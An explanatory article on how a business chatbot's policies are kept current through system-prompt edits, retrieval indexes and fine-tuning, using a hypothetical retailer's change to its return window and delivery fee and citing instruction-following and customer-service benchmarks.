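# Retrieval, fine-tuning and system prompts for keeping a business chatbot's policies current

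## How a business chatbot comes to state a policy

A business chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, on its website, in its app or by text message. Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and which compose replies piece by piece. Customers ask what delivery costs, whether they can return an item or when their refund will arrive. The company has a policy on each of these, meaning a rule, price or term that it wants the chatbot to state or apply. Policies change, sometimes weekly, but the model isn't automatically updated when they do.

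The company can close that gap in three ways. It can edit the standing instructions that go to the model with every question. It can have software look up the current text or price when a customer asks. Or it can train the model further, so that it produces the new answer without being given the policy each time. Companies often combine these methods.

### A retailer changes two policies

A hypothetical online retailer changes its terms for orders placed from 1 March. It accepts returns for 21 days after delivery instead of 30, and charges $5.90 for delivery instead of $4.90. Its policies fill 60 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 60,000 tokens in total. A token is the unit of text in which models read and providers bill, roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the policies run to about 45,000 words. The retailer's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and makes three calls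 to the model in each, for a total of 30,000 calls a day.

The retailer's collection is small for a policy library. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an invented bank's support bot has to search 698 documents containing 194,562 tokens in all, about three times the retailer's total.

The new policy's effective date, the date from which it applies, is 1 March, and the order date determines which version covers a customer. Suppose two customers receive their parcels on 3 March. The one who ordered on 27 February can return hers until 2 April, while the one who ordered on 1 March has until 24 March. If both ask the bot on 28 March whether they can still return their parcels, the correct answer is yes for the first and no for the second. The old rule therefore still applies to some customers for weeks after the new one takes effect, and a bot that no longer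 had the 30-day limit would give the first customer the wrong answer.

### From the question to the answer

On 28 March the first customer types, "Can I still return these boots?" The retailer's software puts this question into a context, which is all the text the model reads for one answer: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the software has found, and the results of any lookups. *Context windows*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the context a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data on which the model trained.

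The system prompt is the company's standing text, which the software places at the start of the context, before the customer's message, in every request. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a widely used test for customer-service bots, contains one for a retailer. Under this prompt, the bot must identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. It must list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before recording it. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and pass the customer to a human only when the request falls outside what the bot can do.

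The model then continues the text. Anthropic explains that developers first train a model to predict the next word from the words before it. They later refine it to answer questions and follow instructions. All of this training shapes the weights, the numbers inside the model, which stay fixed while it answers. The reply therefore depends on both the context and the weights.

In the boots example, the model can't answer on the first call because the context doesn't include the order date. A competent model outputs a request for a lookup instead of a reply. The software runs the lookup, adds the order record (ordered 27 February, delivered 3 March) to the context and calls the model again. With both the record and the return policy in the context, the bot can answer that she has until 2 April. When she asks what delivery would cost on a replacement pair, a third call produces "$5.90". The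 software resends the whole conversation with each call because the model retains nothing between calls.

Even today's date has to come in this way. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving material from the context into the weights, reports that a bot in the τ²-Bench test receives the date of the conversation in a separate message, alongside the policy, the tool descriptions and the earlier turns. Without that message, the model could not reliably tell whether 21 days have passed.

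Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, put the whole process into one expression. They describe the customer-service bot of Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. In simplified form, the model chooses its next action *a* with probability

π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*, *c*)

where *h* is the conversation so far, including every lookup result, *c* is the standing material (the procedure the bot must follow, its tools, its prompt), and θ stands for the weights. If the retailer wants a different answer about returns, it has to change *c*, *h* or θ, because the expression has no other terms.

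### Three places for a policy

A retailer can write "Returns: 21 days from delivery for orders placed from 1 March, 30 days for earlier orders" into the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. To update the policy, the retailer edits the text, and the next request carries the new version. Some designs put every rule in the prompt. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) describes a test with 30 generated fictional companies and 882 rules in all, about 29 per company. Each bot's prompt contains its company's complete list of rules, its role, a statement that it has no tools, and the kinds of response it can give.

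**Retrieval** means finding text or data relevant to a question when it is asked and placing it in the model's input. The software splits the 60 documents into passages small enough to search and insert, and keeps them in a searchable index. Updating a policy means replacing the document and refreshing the index. For a delivery fee, it can mean changing one number in a database that the bot queries.

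Lewis, Perez and colleagues proposed this technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), partly because models that store their knowledge in weights "cannot easily expand or revise their memory". They tested it on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With an index of Wikipedia from the matching year, their model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, it got 12% or less right. They changed only the index, not the weights, so the answers evidently followed the documents. But about three in ten answers were wrong even with the right index, and although models have improved greatly since, an up-to-date index does not by itself guarantee a correct answer.

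**Fine-tuning** is further training that changes a model's weights, in this case so that it answers according to the company's policy. The retailer would collect example conversations that give the 21-day answer, train the model on them, test the result and switch the bot to the new model. The provider has to allow this. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. A retailer starting now would need another provider or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used for Keeta.

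OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for developers, compares fine-tuning to attending six months of classes before an exam, and the system prompt and retrieval to bringing the textbook. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that the model has always had some training already. The retailer can decide what goes into its prompt and its index, but it can't start with an untrained model. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 11.8% of the questions in one set correctly even when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, because it had the knowledge from training. This is useful for trivia but hazardous for a shop, since a model trained on thousands of return policies can produce a plausible one when the retailer's own is missing. And if the model has learned a rule that conflicts with one in the context, the rule in the context must override it every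 time for the bot to be right.

### Facts, rules and manner

The retailer's policies change at different rates. The delivery fee is a fact, a single value that may change several times a year, and product prices may change daily. The return window is a rule. It changes less often, but it has conditions and an effective date, so the bot has to apply it to an order and can't just recite it. Manner covers how formal the bot sounds, how it treats an angry customer, and when it hands over to a person, and a company may leave it unchanged for years.

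OpenAI's guide makes nearly the same distinction on technical grounds. It recommends supplying context when the model's knowledge is missing, out of date or proprietary, and training when the format varies, the tone is off or the model follows its reasoning inconsistently. On this advice, prices clearly belong in the context, and tone can be trained into the model. Rules are harder to place because stating the current return window takes up-to-date knowledge, while applying it correctly to a late parcel and a February order takes consistent behavior.

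Keeta trains its bot to follow procedures but supplies the procedures themselves in the model's input. Business owners can therefore revise them on their own schedule without retraining the model. When Jiang and colleagues do retrain it, they use failures from several versions of the procedures and judge each against the version in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whichever version it receives. Over five rounds, the share of conversations in which inspection found a failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. These are the company's own figures for its own system, and the improvement covers all kinds of error, so they don't show how well the bot handles a rule that has just changed.

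The boundary between manner and rules can also shift. "Hand over politely" describes manner, whereas "hand over any refund above $500" is a rule that contains a fact. A company that fine-tuned its model on that rule would have to train it again when the threshold changed.

### Five measures of an update

The measure of staleness is update lag, the time from when a new policy takes effect to when the bot reliably states it. If customers write evenly through the day, each hour of lag exposes about 417 of the retailer's conversations to the old terms. The new policy takes effect at midnight on 1 March, and a good result is a lag of minutes. Switching early is also an error, because a bot that switched on 27 February would quote $5.90 to customers who owe $4.90.

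One correct answer soon after a policy changes doesn't show that a chatbot will state the new policy reliably. In the banking test by Shi and colleagues, the best combination of model and search completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, but no combination completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Those tasks required 18.6 documents on average, far more than a question about delivery does, and newer models may well do better.

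A **source conflict** occurs when two things the model draws on give different answers to the same question. For example, a retailer may update its returns page but forget its gift guide, which still lists 30 days. Or the documents may agree while the model's weights hold the old figure from last year's fine-tuning. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes such conflicts in a test where a developer must write a support policy from an online retailer's records. Some of the documents disagree, and a few rules are known only to the operations lead. In the gift guide example, the bot should apply the version in force for the customer's order, and someone at the retailer should learn that the guide is outdated. Two figures with clear dates, such as 30 days before 1 March and 21 days after, do not conflict.

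An **invented policy** is a rule the bot states that no company source contains, a form of what researchers call hallucination. A bot that tells a March customer she has 30 days is giving a stale policy, but one that tells her delivery is free above $50, when the retailer has never offered that, has invented one. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for this sort of mistake in 2024. Some designers try to forbid invented policies outright. The service prompt in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of retail selling, prohibits the bot from stating any return period, condition or cost that the written policy doesn't contain. A good result for the retailer is a bot that invents no terms and, when the library doesn't cover a question, says so or hands the conversation over.

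If a customer complains on 10 April that the bot promised her 30 days on 12 March, the retailer needs an audit trail, a stored record of what the bot was given and what it said. A good record lets an employee find the system prompt version, the retrieved passages, the order data and the reply within minutes. Written instructions suit this well. *ESCROW* (2026), a system for maintaining a bot's written procedures, produces a versioned record of every change in plain language. Knowledge in a model's weights is harder to audit. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its provenance as "difficult to trace". The retailer can log which model answered, but no log will identify the training example that led to the bot's answer.

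**Cost per update.** The cost of an update includes the staff time, computing and testing that one change requires, plus whatever the change adds to later calls. Belcic and Stryker, in *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering*, an IBM explainer, rank prompt editing as requiring the least time and resources and fine-tuning as arguably the most. Their ranking concerns setup, and the cost of later calls can change it. Adding 100 tokens to the system prompt adds 3 million tokens a day over 30,000 calls, and pasting in the entire library would add 1.8 billion. For a new return window and a one-dollar rise in the delivery fee, a good result is an hour or so of staff time, including tests, and little change in the cost per conversation.

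## Changing the system prompt

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to update the bot, but the edit helps only if every copy of the bot receives it, the model follows it, and the new text accurately expresses what the company meant.

### From the edit to the answer

An employee edits the lines on returns and delivery in the system prompt, which may be a file in the program's code, a record in a database or a field in a chatbot vendor's console. After she saves the new version, someone deploys it, meaning that the bot's servers start to use it. With a database record, saving may be enough. With a file in the code, the company has to release the program again, which takes minutes at some firms and days at others. Every new request after deployment includes the new text.

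Conversations already open when the prompt changes can still contain the old policy. A customer who starts chatting at 23:50 on 28 February may still be there when the new prompt takes effect at midnight. If the software fetches the prompt again for each call, the bot's next answer uses the new text, but the conversation still contains its earlier statement that delivery costs $4.90. If the software fixes the prompt when a conversation begins, the old text applies until the conversation ends, and a text-message thread can stay open for days. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to obey rules on style, language and format over 50 turns. When the testers replaced a rule halfway through, compliance returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. Switching the prompt mid-conversation therefore seems to work for a while, but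 starting a fresh conversation is safer.

After the system prompt changes, the company's own caches are the ones to check. Its servers may keep a copy of the prompt for ten minutes, say, and send the old text until they refresh it. Some bots also store finished answers to common questions, so a customer can receive an outdated "$4.90" without any call to the model. The model provider's cache is less of a problem because it reuses stored processing only where the text matches exactly. This makes repeated calls cheaper, but the provider still processes the edited part of a prompt afresh.

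The retailer may also run separate bots on its website, in its app and by text message, each with its own copy of the prompt. If the employee forgets to update one, that bot will quote the old fee until somebody notices. It's better to keep the policy lines in one shared record that every bot reads.

Most of these delays stop mattering if the retailer deploys the edit early, which it can do if the text includes the effective date. A rule with one answer for orders placed before 1 March and another for later orders is already correct on 25 February. As long as the software supplies today's date and the order date, the retailer can deploy the rule that day, check all its bots, and have no update lag when 1 March begins.

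### Rewriting the rule or appending a correction

Suppose the old prompt has these two lines among 40 or so others:

> Returns: customers can return items within 30 days of delivery.
> Delivery: $4.90 per order.

The safer edit replaces both:

> Customers can return items within 21 days of delivery for orders placed on or after 1 March, and within 30 days of delivery for orders placed before 1 March.
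> Delivery costs $5.90 for orders placed on or after 1 March and $4.90 for orders placed before 1 March.

A hurried employee might leave the old lines where they are and add a sentence at the very end:

> UPDATE: The return window is now 21 days and delivery costs $5.90.

This goes wrong whichever line the model follows. If it follows the old one, it tells March customers they have 30 days, and if it follows the update, it tells the customer who ordered on 27 February that she has 21 days, when she has 30. Adding the date to the correction would help, but the prompt would still contain the earlier line giving everyone 30 days. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on steering models with written instructions, cites studies in which outputs became significantly less stable when guidelines multiplied or conflicted. The next price change would add another correction. In an experiment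 by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov cites, models became steadily worse at naming an item's latest value as outdated values accumulated.

Repeating a rule word for word at the end of the prompt can help. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, models fulfilled 22.3 percentage points more of the requirements when the testers repeated all of them at the end of the input. Those models are now old, and the requirements were scattered through the dialogue, so repetition may do little for a current model with a short prompt. A retailer that repeats its return window also has to update both copies when the window changes.

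Software can tidy up a prompt that has accumulated many corrections. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes an "instruction compiler", a single call to a language model that groups instructions by category, merges redundant ones and adds a note on precedence where two conflict. Such a compiler can't supply an effective date that the retailer left out. In the paper, it helped weak models considerably but made no difference to strong ones or made them slightly worse.

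### How many rules a prompt can hold

Models follow a long list of rules less reliably than a short one, and they can drop a rule without any warning appearing. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known measurement of this problem. It tested 20 models by having them write a business report that included a list of 10 to 500 specified words, each counting as one instruction. At 500, the best model included 68% of the words. Some models were almost flawless up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily or dropped off early. Models were also more likely to follow instructions near the start of the list, and Kutomanov notes that this bias peaked at 150 to 200 instructions.

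Those figures are out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models performed much as they had in 2025, which suggests the repeat was faithful. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half, while GPT 5.5 still included 99%, despite a dip at 4,000. Arize acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following rules.

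Models do much worse on stricter tests with more varied rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once. The rules set a word range, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word and an exact closing sentence, and required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay passed only if it broke none.

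| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

*Share of essays that obeyed every rule, from Eliav.*

Much of the difference between the two tests comes from the scoring. Arize measured the share of instructions that a model followed, while Eliav measured the share of essays with no mistakes. If a model obeys each rule independently with probability *p*, it obeys all *n* with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Sonnet 5's 24% at 40 rules would then correspond to a *p* of about 96.5%. The same *p* would give about 6% at 80 rules, or 9 perfect essays in Eliav's 160 trials. Sonnet 5 produced none, so it probably also obeyed individual rules less often as the list grew, or some rules made others harder to follow.

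Neither test closely resembles a support prompt, where most rules apply only in certain cases. A customer's question about returning boots involves the return window, the identity check, the confirmation step and the rules on tone, but not the other 30-odd rules. The number of rules that apply at once does affect accuracy. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on rules that each required replacing one word in a meaningless text with another. It could follow about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

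However, conditional rules are harder to follow than "include this word". AgentIF, another test that Kutomanov describes, uses long instructions from real applications, with conditions and tool descriptions. The best model tested followed every part of the instruction in fewer than 30% of cases. These tests don't establish a safe number of rules for a retailer's prompt. A few dozen rules, most of them conditional, looks manageable for a current model, but a prompt with several hundred needs testing on the retailer's own questions.

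### How long a prompt can be

The retailer's whole library of 60,000 tokens would fit into the prompt of any current model, so nobody would have to choose what to include. But longer prompts cost more and can make answers less accurate. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma makes a search database and so has a commercial interest in short prompts, but later work partly supports the finding.

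Eliav generated a catalog of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training, and asked models for single facts from extracts of different lengths. Every model answered 98% to 100% of questions correctly up to a nominal 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% when the catalog was in plain text, but stayed above 80% in the other three formats. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, depending on the format. The retailer's library is short enough that a model should reliably find a single figure in it.

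Questions with a false assumption caused trouble much sooner. Eliav asked the models to confirm wrong figures, much as a March customer might ask, "I have 30 days, don't I?" The models almost never agreed, but they often declined to answer. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 declined 70% of the time and Sonnet 5 declined 32% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly ever did. A customer who gets no answer will probably write again or ask for a person.

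Eliav's questions also included the name of the relevant entry, but customers rarely use the policy's words. In NoLiMa, an older test that Kutomanov summarizes, the question and the relevant passage shared no wording, and 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as on short inputs. Newer models may do far better, but the retailer still has good reason to limit the prompt to rules that many conversations need and fetch the rest on demand.

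### Tests with simulated customers

τ-bench, first published in 2024, is much closer to customer service than writing essays under odd constraints is. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) explain in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that each of its domains, such as an airline or a retailer, consists of a written policy, a database and tools the bot can use to look up or change records. A second language model plays the customer from a script. The bot has to carry out permitted requests and refuse the others, and the test compares the outcome with the expected one. τ²-bench added a telecom domain in which the customer must do some of the work, such as changing settings on a phone, and τ³-bench corrected faulty tasks.

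The usual score, pass^*k*, is the chance that a bot succeeds at the same task *k* times in a row. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, it is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over all tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A bot that gets a refund right three times out of four scores 75% on pass^1 and nothing on pass^4. The stricter figure matters to a company whose customers all expect the same treatment.

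*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) and *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) both give scores for bots that had the policy in their prompt and no further help.

| Model | Domain | pass^1 | pass^4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Retail | 80% | 60% | Kang and colleagues |
| GPT 5.4 | Airline | 64% | 46% | Kang and colleagues |
| GPT 5.4 | Telecom | 38% | 19% | Kang and colleagues |
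| Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail | 87% | 75% | Choi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline | 62% | 44% | Choi and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Retail | 82% | 70% | Choi and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Airline | 66% | 58% | Choi and colleagues |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the airline tasks, with a pass^4 of 72% in Kang and colleagues' runs. Developers have released stronger models since, and setups differ widely. Choi and colleagues report telecom scores of about 98% on the public leaderboard, compared with 38% in the table. A retailer shouldn't take any of these figures as the error rate of its own bot.

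Some of the failures come from errors in the test itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and uses only the other 26. The researchers ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Even the latest models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind of error a chatbot would make if it missed a change to a fee or return window.

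If the model doesn't reliably follow the prompt, a company can add a second model to supervise it. In PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues' system, a language model first turns the written policy into a flowchart of required steps. Each time the customer writes, a verifier (another model call) works out where each request stands in the flowchart and sends the bot instructions for the next step. If the bot tries to change a record before completing the required steps, the software blocks the first attempt and calls the verifier again. With GPT 5.4, the average pass^4 over the three domains rose from 42% to 62%.

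Almost all of that gain came from telecom, where repairs follow a fixed order, and from the airline. In retail the score rose from 60% to 61%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Putting the flowchart into the bot's own prompt lowered pass^4 from 58% to 35% on a set of 40 retail tasks, so more detailed instructions can hurt performance. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $4,000 a day for the retailer. The retailer would presumably also have to regenerate and check the flowchart after every policy change, which would use up some of the time that a prompt edit saves. The verifier is hard to justify for a return window and a delivery fee.

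### When the written rule is wrong

PolicyGuide assumes that the written policy is right. Choi and colleagues, at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started from the opposite assumption. They distinguish an execution failure, in which the bot doesn't follow the written policy, from an alignment failure, in which it follows the policy faithfully but the policy doesn't express what the company wants. They define the gap between the written and the required policy as

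Gap = {(σ, *a*) : π<sub>written</sub>(σ, *a*) ≠ π<sub>required</sub>(σ, *a*)}

Here σ is a situation, *a* is an action, and each π permits or denies *a* in σ. For example, if the prompt gives everyone 21 days, the written policy denies the February customer's return on 28 March but the required policy permits it, so her case is in the gap.

To find real examples, Choi and colleagues examined τ-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed. In some, the answer key contradicted the policy document. Other researchers had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the key and corrected them. Choi and colleagues instead treated the key as what the company intended and the document as a badly written version of it. They found three kinds of gap, each shown here with a similar mistake that the retailer could make.

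| Kind of gap | Rule as written | Rule as intended | A similar slip by the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance pays a full refund for cancellations for health or weather reasons | It pays for any reason that the customer gives | "We accept late returns after illness or a postal strike", with both meant only as examples |
| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | They can also exchange a defective item for an identical one | "21 days from delivery", with no mention of a longer period for faulty goods |
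| False dependency | Customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel can get $50 per passenger | Eligible customers can get it even if they keep their booking | "Orders with the $5.90 delivery fee have a 21-day return window", which omits orders collected in a store |

The researchers then wrote 30 new tasks, 21 for the airline and 9 for the retailer, to test whether a bot could learn the intended rule. They wrote three versions of each of ten original tasks: a simpler one, one with a different customer or booking, and one with added complications. With only the flawed policy in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 1% of the new airline tasks and 31% of the new retail tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 30% and 47%. The scores are low partly because Choi and colleagues had looked for gaps among tasks that these models failed.

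The proposed remedy, PolicyBank, keeps a separate store of notes about the policy. Each note covers one thing the bot can do, such as canceling an insured booking, and sets out when it applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. The bot looks up the relevant notes during a conversation. Before the bot goes into service, a developer runs trial conversations and explains what the bot should have done. A second model then compares each conversation with the developer's explanation and adds a note, revises one or leaves the notes unchanged.

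With these notes, Gemini 3 Pro's success on the airline tasks rose from 1% to 74%. With the researchers' own corrected wording, it reached 90%. PolicyBank therefore closed (74 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 82%, of the gap to the human-written fix, which is the paper's headline figure. On pass^4, it closed only about 55% of the gap, scoring 48% against 87% with the human wording. The best earlier memory system reached only 23% on a single attempt. When the developer reported only success or failure, without explanations, PolicyBank's score fell to 31% on a single attempt and 0% on pass^4.

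The experiment used 30 tasks built around four faulty rules, and each set of new tasks came immediately after the original task on which the bot had received feedback. It therefore measures how well a model can turn a correct explanation into a better rule, not how many faulty rules a company would find in its own policies. The human-written fixes are perhaps the more useful result for the retailer. Gemini 3 Pro was already capable of the tasks, and one or two clear sentences took it from almost complete failure to 87% on four attempts in a row.

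Corrections can introduce new errors. After one complaint about travel insurance, PolicyBank broadened its note on refunds, and the bot then canceled a booking for a customer who wasn't eligible. It narrowed the note again after more feedback. No money was lost because this was a trial, but a live bot would have paid the refund. A retailer that uses such a system would do well to treat each new note as a draft until an employee approves it, then put the approved wording into the policy itself.

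An ordinary edit needs the same caution. Suppose the retailer's new line reads, "From 1 March, customers can return items within 21 days of delivery." The employee who wrote it means orders placed from 1 March, but the sentence could equally refer to returns made from that date. Checking that the bot follows its prompt won't reveal the problem, because the bot does follow it. Someone has to work out the right answers for a few tricky orders, including one from late February, and compare them with the bot's. If the line goes live at midnight without that check, it will have been in the prompt for about 5,000 conversations by noon. The retailer can restore the old text in minutes, but a customer wrongly told that she is too late may never ask again.

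## Retrieving current policy documents and prices

Policies that few conversations need can stay in an index until a customer asks about them, and the delivery fee can stay in a database. To update the bot, the retailer then has to change the index or database, which includes removing text that no longer applies.

### How the software finds a passage

The software prepares the index in advance. It cuts each document into passages, either at the headings or after a fixed number of tokens. At 250 tokens per passage, the retailer's 1,000-token returns document becomes four passages, and the whole library becomes 240. Developers often let neighboring passages overlap by a sentence or two, so that a badly placed cut loses less context.

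A small model called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents what the passage is about. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even when they share few words. "Can I send these boots back?" should get a vector close to that of a passage headed "Returns". The index stores each vector with its passage and details such as the document's name and date.

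When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares that vector with those of the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Texts on the same subject score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

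Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with (3, 4) for the question, (4, 3) for the returns passage and (5, 0) for the delivery passage. Each vector has length 5. The returns passage scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96 and the delivery passage scores (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60, so the returns passage ranks first.

Keyword scoring compares the words themselves. The most common formula, BM25, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question, and raises it more for words that are rare in the library. If "order" occurs in half the retailer's documents and "engraved" in only one, a shared "engraved" counts for much more. Each repetition of a word adds less, and the formula lowers the scores of long passages, which would otherwise match more words by chance. Keyword scoring works well for product codes and exact names, but it can miss the returns passage when a customer writes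 "send back". Some systems combine it with vectors, a hybrid approach that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) lists alongside the two separate methods.

The software places the best few passages in the context. Some systems first have another model, a reranker, rescore a longer list of candidates. Five passages of 250 tokens add 1,250 tokens to a call, compared with 60,000 for the entire library. In many current bots, the model itself decides when to search and writes the query, so it can search again if the first results don't help.

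The retailer's own approved documents are a better source for retrieval than the open web. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT 5.1 on 115 questions about laws that had changed after the models' training. With retrieval from a curated collection of laws, the models scored 0.78 to 0.88 on measures such as reaching the correct outcome and applying the right version of the law. With web search, they scored 0.25 to 0.67. Without either, they scored 0.08 to 0.21 on legal reasoning and choice of version.

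### Updating the index

The retailer edits the returns document in the system that holds its policies, such as the one behind its help pages. The retrieval software then has to detect the change. It can compare the documents with its own copies on a schedule, or the help-page system can signal it whenever someone publishes. The software then splits the updated document into passages and computes their vectors, without reprocessing the other 59 documents.

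It also has to delete the old passages, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the new returns document has three passages instead of four. If the software overwrites passages by number, the old fourth passage stays in the index. It's safer to delete all the document's old passages and add the new ones in a single operation, so that no search happens in between.

The last step is to clear the caches, which may now hold search results as well as finished answers. Open conversations are a problem here too. If the bot retrieves a passage stating the 30-day policy at 23:50, that passage is still in the context when the policy changes at midnight, and the bot may answer from it without searching again.

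The total delay is the sum of four parts:

update lag = publishing delay + detection delay + indexing delay + cache delay

The publishing delay runs from when the policy takes effect until the new document is live. The detection delay then lasts until the software detects the document, the indexing delay until the new passages are searchable, and the cache delay until the last stored copy of the old answer expires. The following table works through these delays for two setups, using assumed but plausible times.

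| Delay | Nightly check | Signal on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | 9 hours (an employee publishes at 09:00) | None (scheduled for midnight) |
| Detection | 17 hours (next check at 02:00) | 1 minute |
| Indexing | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cache | Up to 1 hour | None (software clears it) |
| **Update lag** | **Up to 27 hours 5 minutes** | **6 minutes** |
| Conversations in that time | About 11,300 | About 42 |

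Only some of those customers will ask about returns or delivery, but the difference is still large, and almost all of it comes from waiting. Faster indexing would save a few minutes at most. The retailer can also publish early, as it can with a prompt. If it publishes a document on 25 February that gives both rules and the order dates each one covers, all four delays will end well before 1 March.

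### Missing passages and split rules

A search can fail even when the index is up to date, because customers seldom describe their problem in the policy's words. "The zip on my jacket broke after a week" should retrieve the rule on faulty goods, although it contains neither "faulty" nor "return". A follow-up such as "And the sandals?" contains almost nothing to search for, so the bot has to write a fuller query using the rest of the conversation.

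Models differ greatly in how well they find the right documents. In the banking test by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off found 28% using the same vector search. If a search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it, as Guruprakash and Krithika point out. If the search returns nothing useful, the bot may invent a rule.

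Cutting up documents can also separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one passage ends with "Customers can return items within 21 days of delivery" and the next begins with "For orders placed before 1 March, the limit is 30 days". Both are accurate, but if the search returns only the first, the bot will wrongly tell a customer who ordered in February that she can't return an item 25 days after delivery. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, argue that retrieval is brittle partly for this reason, and that retrieving the best few passages doesn't guarantee complete coverage. They argue this while introducing their own rival method and not as a measured result, but the mechanism is clear enough.

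The retailer can reduce the risk by writing each rule and its exceptions in one paragraph and splitting documents only at headings. It could also search by passage but put the whole document containing each match into the context. Five whole documents would come to 5,000 tokens, a twelfth of the library, and would include the exception along with the rule. Shi and colleagues' bank avoids most of the problem because its documents average 279 tokens and each search returns ten of them whole.

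### Old versions in the index

Search is bad at distinguishing between two versions of a policy. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60 days. Both versions get almost the same cosine similarity with a customer's question because they cover the same topic. The retailer's 30-day and 21-day passages would have this problem too. Keyword scoring wouldn't help, since a customer who asks whether she can still return her boots doesn't mention either number.

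Old versions get into an index in several ways besides incomplete deletion. *ContextNest* (2026) describes systems that index the whole storage area, including the version history, so that searches return archived text alongside current text. Marking a document as withdrawn helps only if the software checks the mark each time it retrieves something. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) explains that checking a document's origin can't catch a withdrawn policy, because the company really did write it.

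In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often search returns outdated text and how much harm that text does. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact had changed, then had a language model write a question about each one, with the current and outdated answers, for a total of 96,124 questions. They searched 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the same articles, first with keyword scoring alone and then with time weighting added, which lowers the score of older documents.

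| Search | Current text in top five | Outdated text in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Without time weighting | 87% | 88% |
| With time weighting | 70% | 50% |

*Share of questions for which the search returned each kind of text, from Ouyang and colleagues.*

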